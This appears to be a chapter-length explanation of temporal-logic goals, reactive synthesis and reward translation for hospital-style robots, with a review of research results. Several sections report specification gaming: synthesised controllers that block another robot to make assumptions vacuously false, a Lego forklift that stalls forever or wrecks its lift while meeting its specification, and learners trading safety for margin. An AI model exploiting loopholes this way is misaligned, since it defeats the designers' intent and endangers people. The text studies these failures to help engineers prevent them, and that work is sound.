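Entering the theatre leads to "failed" from any state. On the trajectory above, the automaton goes through A, A, B, B and C. Since C is an accepting state, the trajectory satisfies the formula.

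Writing out the automaton also reveals a mistake in the formula. State B records that the insulin has been on the robot, but not whether it still is. If the robot loads the insulin, leaves it in the corridor and drives on to ward 3, it satisfies the formula. The engineer can prevent this by replacing the last part with "eventually (ward 3 ∧ insulin)".

The planner now searches through pairs of a hospital state and an automaton state, and its goal is to end in a pair whose automaton state is accepting. This turns a condition on the whole trajectory into an ordinary goal state in a larger model. Giving a reward function more memory is the same idea, and engineers also use such automata to train reinforcement learners on LTL formulas (see the next section).

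*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) compiles PDDL3 constraints into an ordinary planning problem by adding *monitoring facts* to the model. For "sometime at the disinfection station", every action that takes the robot there also makes a new fact true, and the goal includes this fact. For "sometime-before", the new fact becomes a precondition of entering the isolation ward. "Always" needs no new fact, because the compiled model forbids every action that would break the rule. A planner with no support for constraints can then solve the new problem.

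Compilation makes the planning problem larger. Earlier compilers had to write out a separate version of each action for every combination of objects. With 100 blocks, an action that picks up a tower of two blocks has 9,900 versions. The two new compilers avoid this step, and their output is orders of magnitude shorter. The number of states in an automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

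### Planning as a game

Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts, but in a real hospital, people move beds and press lift buttons. *Reactive synthesis* therefore divides the facts into those the robot controls and those its environment controls. It then searches for a *strategy*, a rule for choosing each move based on everything that has happened so far. The strategy must make the formula true whatever the environment does.

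This is a game between the robot and its environment. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) solves it for finite trajectories by working backwards. The method starts with the accepting states of an automaton, in which the robot has already won. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the robot has a move that leads to a winning state whatever the environment does, until there are none left to add. If the starting state is among the winning ones, the robot has a winning strategy.

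For example, suppose the robot can get from the lobby to ward 3 by lift or by a corridor, and someone may leave a bed in the corridor permanently. The lobby is a winning state if the lift always works. If the corridor is the only route, the lobby is not a winning state, even if beds block the corridor only once a year, because the game has no probabilities and a rare obstruction counts as much as a certain one.

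Building a controller from a linear temporal logic (LTL) formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Many robotics tools therefore use a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), for which the time grows only with the square of the number of states. GR(1) allows conditions on the starting state, safety rules and goals of the form "always eventually φ".

A robot can complete very few tasks if its environment may do anything. Engineers therefore state an assumption A about the environment, such as "people always eventually move their beds", and a guarantee G that the robot must fulfil. The specification is "A implies G".

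### The robot that blocks the other robot

An implication is also true when its first part is false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show what this can lead to with two robots in a maze of six squares:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | Our robot's goal | Free | Other robot's goal |
| **Lower row** | Other robot's goal and start | Free | Our robot's goal and start |

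Walls separate the upper and lower squares on the left and right, so the robots can change rows only in the middle. In each round, the other robot moves first, then ours sees where it is and moves. Each can move at most one square and can't enter an occupied one.

The guarantee G is that our robot keeps visiting both of its goals forever. This would be impossible if the other robot stayed in a middle square forever. The assumption A is therefore that the other robot also keeps visiting both of its own goals, so it always leaves the middle eventually.

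The designers intended our robot to let the other go first. Our robot waits at the lower right until the other has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower middle square. When the other robot reaches its goal at the upper right, ours moves up and turns left to its own goal. On the way back, the two do the same in reverse. Both robots reach their goals infinitely often, so A and G are both true.

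The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. If the other robot sets off, ours waits until the other robot has gone to the upper row, then drives to the lower left square and stays there forever, so the other robot can never return to that goal. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, ours parks in the middle passage and traps it in its starting corner.

In both cases A is false, because our robot prevents the other one from continuing to visit its goals. G is also false, because our robot never completes its own rounds. But "A implies G" is true, so this strategy satisfies the specification just as well as one that doesn't block the other robot.

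Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) describes a case with a physical robot, a Lego forklift that carries cargo between stations. Maoz and Ringert assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift is standing still, and that driving forward eventually takes it out of a station. The forklift sometimes drove forward, sensed that it was still at the station after one step, and stopped forever. Because it was standing still, it could never leave the station, so the second assumption was false and the forklift was not required to do anything more.

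### Leaving the other robot a chance

Requiring "A and G" instead of "A implies G" would not solve the problem. The other robot might stand still whatever ours does, so no strategy for our robot can guarantee A.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require the strategy to be *non-conflicting*, which means that at every point in the game, the environment must still be able to make the assumptions about it true. This rules out the strategy in which our robot parks for good at the lower left, because the other robot could then no longer satisfy those assumptions. Their algorithm finds the polite strategy for the maze. It is somewhat more complex than the usual algorithm for GR(1), but its running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

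If the environment fulfils its assumptions whenever it can, both A and G will be true. However, the requirement only ensures that the environment can still fulfil its assumptions. Our robot could still block the other one for an hour every time before moving on.

No LTL formula can state this requirement, because an LTL formula is about one trajectory at a time. A system satisfies the formula if each of its possible trajectories does, so it still satisfies the formula if we remove some of those trajectories.

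LTL formulas cannot express the non-conflicting requirement. Suppose that in one system the other robot can, at every round, either keep circling in the upper row or go to its goal in the lower row. In a second system, it can only keep circling. The first system is non-conflicting because the robot can always still reach its goal, but the second is not. Every trajectory of the second system is also a trajectory of the first, so any LTL formula that is true of the first system is also true of the second. No formula can therefore accept the first system and reject the second.

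The formula would have to describe what *could* happen. The instruction "always be able to return to the charging station" poses the same difficulty, and no single reward can express it in every building. *Branching-time* logics can describe such possibilities. In one of them, the requirement for a single goal is written AG EF goal, which means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to the goal.

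### Failures that tools can find

Engineers can find blocking strategies without watching a robot. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) describes a specification language and a set of tools, one of which checks whether the system can force its environment to break the assumptions. If it can, the tool displays a strategy for doing so and highlights a minimal set of assumptions that makes this possible. Maoz and Ringert say the problem is common.

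Tools can also find demands that are too strong. A specification is *unsatisfiable* if no trajectory meets it, and *unrealisable* if the environment can prevent the system from meeting it. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the example of a controller that responds to requests under four rules:

- Every request eventually gets a grant.
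- After a grant or a "clear" signal, there is no grant at the next step.
- While the "clear" signal is on, the "valid" signal is off.
- The controller issues a grant with the "valid" signal on again and again.

If "clear" stays off, the controller can follow all four rules, so the specification is satisfiable. But the environment controls "clear" and can leave it on forever. "Valid" must then stay off, and the controller can't follow the last rule.

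The environment's winning strategy is called a *counter-strategy*, and it shows the engineer what is wrong. Alur and colleagues also use it to suggest missing assumptions. The first counter-strategy in their example keeps both "request" and "clear" on, and one suggestion is to assume that "request" is off again and again. This rules out that counter-strategy, but the environment can still leave "clear" on, so the search must continue. The search must also avoid assumptions that contradict each other, because no environment could satisfy them and any system would then fulfil "A implies G".

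Counter-strategies can be hard to understand in practice. When Maoz and Ringert added a signal that confirmed when the fork had finished moving, their specification became unrealisable, and the counter-strategy had 3,735 states. After stepping through it by hand, they found that the environment could send the confirmation twice in a row. The first confirmation made the controller record that the forklift was loaded, and the second immediately cancelled that record. They fixed the specification by changing one assumption.

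A formula can also, by mistake, be true for the wrong reason. Suppose the formula is "always, if a nurse presses the call button, the robot eventually comes". If the engineers forgot to connect the button in their model, nobody can ever press it, so the formula is true even of a robot that never moves. Logicians call this *vacuous* truth, and the blocking strategy in the maze exploits it on a larger scale.

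In the 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed an automatic check for vacuity. It replaces part of the formula with something impossible and tests the formula again. Here the new formula is "always, if a nurse presses the call button, something impossible eventually happens". If this is also true, the robot's response made no difference to the first result. The engineers still have to find out why. They may have made a mistake in the model, or the formula may be about an emergency that cannot arise in this building. Spectra has a simpler check that highlights assumptions and guarantees that are trivially true or false.

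### Failures that tools can't find

These checks compare the parts of a specification with each other and with a model, so they can't detect when the specification differs from what the hospital wants.

For example, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that brings the insulin next year still satisfies "eventually ward 3". If the patient needs it within 20 minutes, a planner can enforce that limit only if the engineer thinks to specify it. Adding the limit may also make the specification unrealisable, because a crowd in the corridor can delay the robot for longer than that.

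Engineers sometimes weaken a goal to make it realisable, and this can create new loopholes. The forklift was supposed to keep delivering cargo, but obstacles could prevent that. Maoz and Ringert therefore required only that at least one of three conditions hold again and again: the forklift drops its cargo, someone has pressed the emergency button, or there is a low obstacle in front of the forklift. The forklift can meet this requirement by standing in front of a low obstacle forever.

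The planner also treats all plans or strategies that satisfy a formula as equal. In the game for finite trajectories, De Giacomo and Vardi describe the choices that remain at the end as "equally good", and their method may return any of them. In an experiment with the forklift, the specification lacked a rule against lifting cargo when the fork was already up. One synthesised controller did this and destroyed the lifting mechanism. The controller satisfied its specification, so checking it against the specification would not have found the fault. Maoz and Ringert then added the missing rule.

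Assumptions can also be false in the real building. In an early version, Maoz and Ringert assumed that the forklift would have a clear view after turning. They inspected the synthesised controller and found nothing wrong with it. Then the forklift drove into a corner of the room, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped.

Sensor errors had worse consequences. The specification assumed that the forklift would meet at most two low obstacles between stations, and the controller's guarantees, including the apparently firm rule to stop for obstacles, applied only while that assumption held. When an unsteady distance sensor kept detecting and losing the same obstacle, the count went above two, and the forklift drove on without stopping for obstacles.

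A program can detect broken assumptions while the robot is running, but the robot then needs a way to respond. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to suggest new skills that would let the robot finish its task. In one example, a robot is carrying a full cup to an assembly table when the cup unexpectedly becomes empty, and the robot is not allowed to take an empty cup through the next area. The language model can propose a way back to the loading table. A synthesis tool then checks whether the specification is realisable with the new skill. If it isn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again. This check protects against bad suggestions, provided the robot can actually perform the new skill as described.

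The hardest failures to find involve things the model has no facts for. If it has no fact for "the vase is broken", the planner can't distinguish a plan that breaks the vase from one that doesn't, and an engineer can't write a constraint against breaking it. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that engineers have usually written the model and the goal together by hand, so the goal covers the changes the model can describe. If planners learn their models from data, the person who sets the goal may not know which facts the model contains or exactly what they refer to. She may also expect the planner to have common sense and see no need to mention that it shouldn't injure anyone.

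Learned models could also help, because they may contain many more facts than an engineer would write down. A planner could then detect that its plan would break a vase nobody mentioned, and query the user about it or choose another route. This requires a learning method that records more of an action's effects than the task needs.

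## Translating one kind of goal into another

Engineers sometimes write a goal in one form and need it in another. Suppose the hospital has a temporal-logic formula for deliveries and wants the route learner to follow it. Most learning algorithms can only maximise a reward, so someone has to translate the formula into a reward.

A robot given the formula "eventually ward 3" might have two policies to choose from. Under policy A, it reaches the ward at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck and never arrives. Under policy B, it always arrives at step 100. The obvious reward gives 1 point on arrival and 0 at every other step.

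| | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the formula is true | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| Expected return with γ = 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.366 | A |
| Expected return with γ = 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.905 | B |

Delay does not affect whether the formula is satisfied, but with γ = 0.99 each step of delay reduces the value of arriving by 1%. The effect is as if the robot had a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at every step, and so completed B's long trip only 37% of the time. Any γ above about 0.9989 (the 99th root of 0.9) ranks B first again.

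If the patient needs the insulin within 50 steps, A is the better policy. But engineers who translate a formula normally want to keep its ranking of the policies, and the reward with γ = 0.99 reverses that ranking.

### No discount factor works in every building

The γ the engineers need depends on how often A fails and how long B takes, and a learner starts without either figure. Suppose under B the robot waits for a lift, which comes with probability p at each step and takes the robot straight to the ward. The expected return of waiting is γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)). This exceeds A's 0.9γ only if γ is above (0.9 − p) / (0.9(1 − p)).

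| Chance that the lift comes at each step | Average wait | γ must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 steps | 0.988 |
| 1% | 100 steps | 0.9989 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 0.99989 |

For any γ the engineers choose, a slow enough lift would make it too low. Changing the reward would not solve this either. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no single discounted reward preserves the best policies for "eventually" across all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the robot's entire history.

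Their proof works roughly as follows. Suppose the engineers have chosen a reward and a γ. In a building where the lift is permanently broken and the corridor is always open, taking the corridor must earn more reward than waiting for the lift, by some fixed amount. Now suppose the lift does come, but extremely rarely, and the corridor is very occasionally blocked for good. Waiting is now certain to get the robot to the ward eventually, so it is the better policy according to the formula. But the corridor still earns more, because the returns have hardly changed: the lift almost never comes in the early steps, and discounting shrinks later rewards to almost nothing.

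The same argument applies to "always". With γ = 0.99, a 100-point penalty for entering the operating theatre lowers the robot's discounted return by only 0.004 points if it enters at step 1,000.

Alur and colleagues also review methods that preserve the best policies for any LTL formula once a setting such as γ is close enough to 1. How close it must be again depends on the unknown probabilities, so in practice researchers pick a high default value and hope it is high enough.

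### Reward machines

Many formulas also require memory, which a Markov reward lacks. If the robot must visit the disinfection station before it enters the isolation ward, for example, its position and load don't show whether it has already been to the station.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose to supply the memory with a small automaton that also hands out the rewards. A reward machine consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for changing state after each step, and a rule for the reward. Here is one for the isolation ward, starting in the state "not disinfected":

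| Machine state | What the robot does | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Reaches the disinfection station | Disinfected | 0 |
| Not disinfected | Enters the isolation ward | Failed | 0 |
| Disinfected | Enters the isolation ward | Done | 1 |

Any other step earns nothing and leaves the machine state unchanged. If the robot drives from the pharmacy to the disinfection station and then to the ward, it passes through the corridor twice. It should turn towards the station the first time and towards the ward the second time. The learner therefore works with pairs of a position and a machine state, as the planner does with its automaton, and an ordinary algorithm like Q-learning can then maximise the reward.

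With 1,000 positions and four machine states, the learner has 4,000 pairs to explore. Toro Icarte and Klassen avoid much of this exploration by giving the learner access to the machine, whereas most algorithms treat the reward as a black box. If the robot enters the ward without disinfection, it receives no reward, but the learner can look up what reward the same step would have brought in the state "disinfected" and learn from that as well. It can also train a separate policy for each stage of the task or create shaping rewards automatically. In experiments with small discrete worlds and continuous control, these methods reduced the experience that learners needed and improved their policies.

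A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but it has only finitely many states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. For example, it can't check that the robot brings back as many trays as it took out if there is no upper limit on the number. The machine's memory doesn't solve the problem of the slow lift either, because the impossibility theorem also covers discounted reward machines.

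### Averaging over the long run

The alternative is to stop discounting and use the average reward per step over an infinite trajectory. For "eventually ward 3", the engineers can give the robot 1 point for every step from its arrival onwards. Policy A then has a long-run average of 0.9 and policy B an average of 1. The first 100 steps still matter after 1,000 steps, when the two averages are about equal, but their effect vanishes in the long run. For "always", the robot gets 1 point per step until it breaks the rule and nothing afterwards. Alur and colleagues proved that these two translations preserve the best policies whatever the probabilities are.

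"Always eventually" is harder to translate into rewards. Suppose the robot should return to the charging station repeatedly, and earns 1 point for each step there. If it is certain to return once every 10,000 steps, it satisfies the formula but averages 0.0001 points per step. If it has a 90% chance of parking at the station forever and a 10% chance of getting stuck elsewhere, it averages 0.9 points per step but has only a 90% chance of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that every reward machine whose only information is whether the robot is at the station has this problem in some building. They left open whether a machine with more information could avoid it in every building.

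*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) settled the question with a translation that works for every LTL formula. The translation needs a reward machine because an average of Markov rewards cannot express some tasks, such as a car visiting a petrol station exactly once. With Markov rewards, a car that makes the visit and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average as one that never leaves. A reward machine with the states "not yet", "once" and "more than once" can express the task by giving 1 point for each step spent in "once".

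In the general construction, the machine tracks the formula's automaton and records every transition the robot has made. It uses this record to find loops that the robot could follow forever while satisfying the formula. The robot then earns 1 point for each step it stays on such a loop. A robot that returns to its charger every 10,000 steps can therefore average the full 1 point per step, because the reward is for staying on the loop, not for being at the charger.

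In general, recording transitions makes the machine exponentially large. If the engineers know which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about as large as the formula's automaton is enough. The translation also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the robot always knows which state it is in. Neither condition holds in a real corridor with noisy sensors.

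It comes with a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k and ever smaller error tolerances. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm produces is optimal, but nobody can tell from the data whether that round has come.

### What a learner can guarantee

Other learning algorithms have this uncertainty too. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of steps that doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. They proved that this is possible exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. "At ward 3 within 20 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually ward 3" and "never in the theatre" don't.

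To see why, imagine a lobby with a red and a green button. One of them opens the door to ward 3 with a small probability p per press. The other one, with the same probability, locks the robot in a storeroom forever. In a second building, the buttons are the other way round. Until something happens, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in, and the chance that anything happens in N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose correctly with 90% confidence in both buildings, it needs at least

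N = ln 0.2 / ln(1 − p)

presses. That is 161 presses for p = 1% and about 16,000 for p = 0.01%. Since the engineers don't know p, no number that they fix in advance is enough.

Yang and colleagues ran several published algorithms on a task like this one, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. With enough samples, the algorithms almost always found a good policy, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell.

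The probability of satisfying an "always" rule is also extremely sensitive to tiny errors in the model. Suppose a parked robot must never roll into the corridor. If its brake never slips, parking satisfies the rule with probability 1. If the brake slips once in a trillion steps, a robot that runs forever will eventually roll out, so the probability is 0. Alur and colleagues use an example with this structure to prove that no learner can give such a guarantee for safety rules. A discounted return would differ by only about one part in ten billion between the two brakes. That is closer to how a hospital would see it, since the chance of a slip in ten years of one-second steps is about 0.03%.

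### Why learners succeed anyway

Researchers have trained many policies on temporal-logic tasks. The impossibility theorems don't contradict their results, because they rule out only a method that works in every conceivable building. In an actual hospital the lift comes within minutes, and a γ of 0.999 may be high enough, but the engineers have no proof of this that relies on the training data alone.

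Most methods also replace the formula with something easier to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, showed that a learner can give guarantees for any objective whose score is nearly settled after a fixed number of steps. Discounted rewards have this property, and so do discounted reward machines. With 1 point on arrival, the steps needed to settle the score to within 0.01 are:

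- about 460 for γ = 0.99
- about 4,600 for γ = 0.999
- about 46,000 for γ = 0.9999

For "eventually", no number of steps is large enough, because the robot might still arrive at step one million. The engineers therefore face a trade-off in choosing γ. With γ closer to 1, the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula in more buildings, but the learner has to look further ahead. The guarantee also covers only the substitute reward, so with γ = 0.99 a learner can reliably find policy A, which is best for the reward but not for the formula.

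The 2021 paper lists other ways to avoid the problem. Engineers can state a deadline, which the hospital probably wanted anyway. They can also use prior knowledge. If they know that every possible result of the robot pressing a button occurs at least 1% of the time, then after 500 presses without a result, there is less than a 1% chance that the button does anything. Or they can accept an algorithm that reports how far its policy may be from the best one, although the reported range can be as uninformative as "anywhere between 0 and 1".

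In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls the existing methods that come with proofs impractical, because it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the proofs depend and because the methods need so much experience. Shao's algorithm needs less experience because, like the algorithms that learn with reward machines, it also learns from what would have happened at each step if the automaton had been in a different state.

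### From yes or no to a margin

A formula that is only true or false gives a learner little information, since it is false both for a trip that ends one metre from the ward and for one that ends in the car park. *Signal temporal logic* describes measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, and attaches a time limit to each temporal operator. Each formula also has a *robustness score*, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it.

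Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use such a score as a reward for robots. They make the time limits optional, because a wrong guess about how long each part of a task should take can make it impossible. The program calculates the score from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| not φ | The score of φ with its sign reversed |
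| φ and ψ | The lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The higher of the two scores |
| always φ | The lowest score of φ at any step |
| eventually φ | The highest score of φ at any step |

A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false. For example, if a quantity is 11 at the first step and 5 at the second, "below 10" scores −1 and 5 at those steps, so "eventually below 10" scores 5, the larger of the two.

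The sign of the score always shows whether a single trajectory satisfies the formula. But a learner maximises the average score over many trajectories, and this can change the goal. Suppose the robot must always stay more than 50 cm from people. In a narrow corridor, it always passes them at 60 cm. In the atrium, it passes them at 150 cm on nine trips out of ten, but on the tenth somebody steps out and it passes at 20 cm.

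| Route | Trips that satisfy the rule | Average score | Average score, capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Atrium | 90% | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 |

A robot that maximises the margin would go through the atrium, even though it breaks the rule there on every tenth trip, because the large margin on the other nine makes up for it. Capping each trip's score at 10, as in the last column, fixes this. The extra metre of distance in the atrium then adds nothing to the score, and the corridor is the better route again.

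The score also depends on the units. Suppose a trip leaves 30 cm to spare on the distance rule and 5 minutes to spare on a deadline. "And" takes the lower number. If the engineers measure distance in centimetres, the score is 5 and the robot can raise it only by hurrying. If they measure in metres, the score is 0.3 and the robot can raise it only by keeping further away from people. The original formula did not trade minutes against metres.

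The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so once the robot has passed somebody at 20 cm, passing ten more people at the same distance doesn't change the score.

Even so, the robustness score can be a better guide than a hand-written reward. Li and colleagues trained a simulated three-joint arm to reach a target while avoiding two obstacles. Their formula required the arm eventually to stay within 0.2 units of the target, which capped the overall score at 0.2. One of the hand-written rewards they compared it with added up the distances to the obstacles, so moving further from them always raised the reward. The arm learned faster and reached better policies with the robustness score, but the researchers judged the policies by robustness, which favours the learner trained on it. They also taught a real robot to place a slice of toast.

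### Seventeen kinds of specification

Subramani and colleagues compared the expressiveness of 17 kinds of specification, covering all 289 ordered pairs. They count one kind as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking of policies that the other can.

Discounted reward machines, LTL formulas and long-run average rewards turn out to be incomparable. Each lacks some ranking that the other two can express:

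| Kind of specification | A ranking that it can't express |
|---|---|
| Reward machine (discounted) | Never entering the theatre is good, and any constant chance of entering it at each step, however small, is equally bad |
| LTL formula | Three fixed routes in strict order of preference, in a building without chance |
| Long-run average reward | A preference between two policies that differ only in the first few steps |

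A discounted return changes only gradually as a policy changes, so it can't sharply separate a policy that never does something from one that hardly ever does it. A temporal-logic formula gives each fixed route either 0 or 1, so at least two of any three routes must tie. A long-run average reward doesn't depend on how a trajectory begins.

Two further kinds of goal can each express something that the other and these three can't. The first applies a function to the expected return, so a hospital could ask for success on at least half of all trips, with no preference for a higher rate. The second, regularised reinforcement learning, adds a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over the actions, for instance to make a security robot's patrols hard to predict.

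Some kinds of specification, such as an arbitrary score for each policy, are more expressive than all of these. Subramani and colleagues suspect that engineers can't optimise any of them in general. They conclude that no kind of specification is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. The expressivity comparisons are theorems, but this conclusion is a judgement, because the researchers didn't study how hard each kind is to optimise.

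Some rankings of policies can't be reproduced by giving each policy a single score, even if the scores can be chosen freely. For example, there may be no suitable scores when safety has strict priority over speed and both can vary continuously.

Some of the theorems need impractical constructions. For example, several rewards together can express any scoring of policies that depends only on how often the robot makes each transition, but this takes one reward for every combination of state, action and next state. A building with 1,000 states and four actions would need 4 million rewards.

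A single ranking in a single environment can make two kinds of goal incomparable, so the results don't show how often the difference will matter to a designer. The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state of the environment, like those that Q-learning normally produces. A robot with a reward machine also uses the machine's state, so the comparison leaves out part of what makes these machines useful. The researchers say that many of their results, but not all, also hold for policies with memory.

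### Refining a formula for a learner

A translation can preserve a formula's meaning and still produce a reward that is too hard to learn from. Suppose the task is "reach the second floor, then reach ward 7", and the second floor includes an annexe whose fire door locks behind the robot. If engineers train a separate policy for each part, the first may learn to enter the annexe, because that counts as reaching the second floor. The second policy then starts with the robot locked in the annexe and can't get it to ward 7.

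Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe a program called AutoSpec that repairs such formulas. It works with a language in which engineers combine tasks of the form "reach this region without leaving that one", using "then" and "or". When a policy for one part succeeds too rarely, the program examines the robot's attempts and tries four changes in turn:

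1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful attempts reached, and forbids areas where attempts failed.
2. It adds a waypoint halfway along the successful attempts.
3. It restricts the starting region to places from which the robot succeeded.
4. It adds a route through another region that the formula already mentions.

The program keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a threshold. In the hospital, it could stop counting the annexe as part of the second floor.

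Every trajectory that satisfies the refined formula provably satisfies the original one too, so the program can't make a task easier by dropping a requirement. However, it may rule out good behaviour, and it can't add a requirement that the engineers forgot.

In random mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the probability of completing the whole task from about 20% to about 60%, while average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. In smaller tests of single repairs, removing a trap from the target region raised success from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90%. The program also helped a simulated robot arm get around an invisible wall.

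All of these repairs depend on examples of success. When the researchers combined AutoSpec with a learner that spread its attempts over all parts of the task at once, the learner never succeeded at some parts, so AutoSpec had no successes from which to work out a repair.

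## How well people and language models write specifications

AutoSpec can refine a formula, but somebody has to write the first version. Few experiments have tested whether goals and formulas are easier to get right than rewards, and they give the idea little support. Researchers commonly assume it because people talk about goals every day and rarely about points and discount factors.

### Goals compared with rewards

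Rani and colleagues tested the assumption on 30 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half of them watched videos of three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each task, these 15 participants wrote a goal and a reward to make a robot behave the same way, producing 45 goals and 45 rewards in total. To set a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To set a reward, they gave points to pairs of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

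Only 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the rewards. The usual mistake was to include a fact that is true only partway through the task. In the hospital example, such a goal would be "the insulin is on the robot, and the insulin is on ward 3". No plan can end with both facts true. The participants had described the task as a series of events, but a goal state describes only how things should be at the end. A reward can include earlier events, because a few extra points for picking up the insulin can be compatible with the intended behaviour.

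In two small follow-up studies, the difference disappeared:

| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also show which facts become false | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts alone | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The first follow-up suggests that many participants in the main study had not noticed that facts can become false again. Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that people find rewards easier when they can attach points to actions. The table doesn't support this conclusion, because the share of correct rewards was higher when participants couldn't do so, but the tasks differed and the groups were small.

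The scoring also favoured rewards a little. An underspecified reward counted as correct, while a goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Four of the 45 rewards in the main study were underspecified. Counting them as wrong lowers the share of correct rewards to 37.8%, still about twice the share of correct goals.

Participants nevertheless preferred goals. Writing a reward took them 81% longer on average than writing a goal, and they rated the workload at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for a goal. About 87% found goals easier to specify. The other 15 participants chose which of three videos matched a given specification, and they were right about equally often for goals (93%) and rewards (91%).

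These tasks had only six or seven facts, nothing happened by chance, and the robot could not get stuck in a loop. The last condition seriously limits the result, because without it a robot that earns points for picking up the suitcase could keep putting it down and picking it up forever, like the robot that paced the corridor.

An engineer would also notice an impossible goal sooner than a reward with a loophole. The planner reports that no plan exists for an impossible goal, which prompts her to look at the goal again, whereas a reward with a loophole still produces a policy.

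### From English to temporal logic

A temporal-logic formula can describe events along the way, which the participants had tried to do with a goal state, but the person writing it has to get the operators right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this problem after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic with a mistake that neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed.

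They gave short translation exercises to students in a logic course and to researchers who already knew the logic, most of whom worked in formal verification. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Suppose the robot must stop one step after anyone presses its stop button. The right formula is

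always (button → next stopped).

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step. If nobody presses the button at that step, the formula is true no matter what the robot does afterwards. In English, "whenever" or just "if" is enough to make a rule permanent, so the omission is easy to overlook.

The second most common kind of error was a formula that allowed too much in some other way. One exercise described a light that is on in exactly one state. In the hospital, the rule might be that the fire door is open at exactly one step. Several people, including researchers, wrote the equivalent of

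eventually (open ∧ next always ¬open).

They seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time that". But the formula is true if the door is open at any step after which it stays shut. A robot that opens the door ten times satisfies it, because the tenth opening meets the condition. A correct version is

¬open until (open ∧ next always ¬open),

which requires the door to be shut at every step before the one that counts. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper.

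Readers had the most trouble with "until". About half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought "φ until ψ" was true even if ψ never happens. By that reading, a robot that carries the insulin forever and never reaches ward 3 would satisfy "insulin until ward 3".

Some of the errors came from the notation. The students' software used the word "after" for the "next" operator, and some students wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one might in English. The software accepted this because it treated the space before "after" as an "and", which gave the formula a different meaning. The software's maintainers agreed to change that rule.

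The participants worked without tools for testing formulas on examples, so engineers may do better in practice. But such a tool helps only if somebody thinks of the right example. Both common errors make a formula too weak, so a planner will still find a plan and report success.

### Checking a finished formula

Since people read formulas more accurately than they write them, a hospital might ask a second engineer to check each one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well such checks work for signal temporal logic. They showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's robots. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

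They were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would have scored 33%, and approving every specification would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

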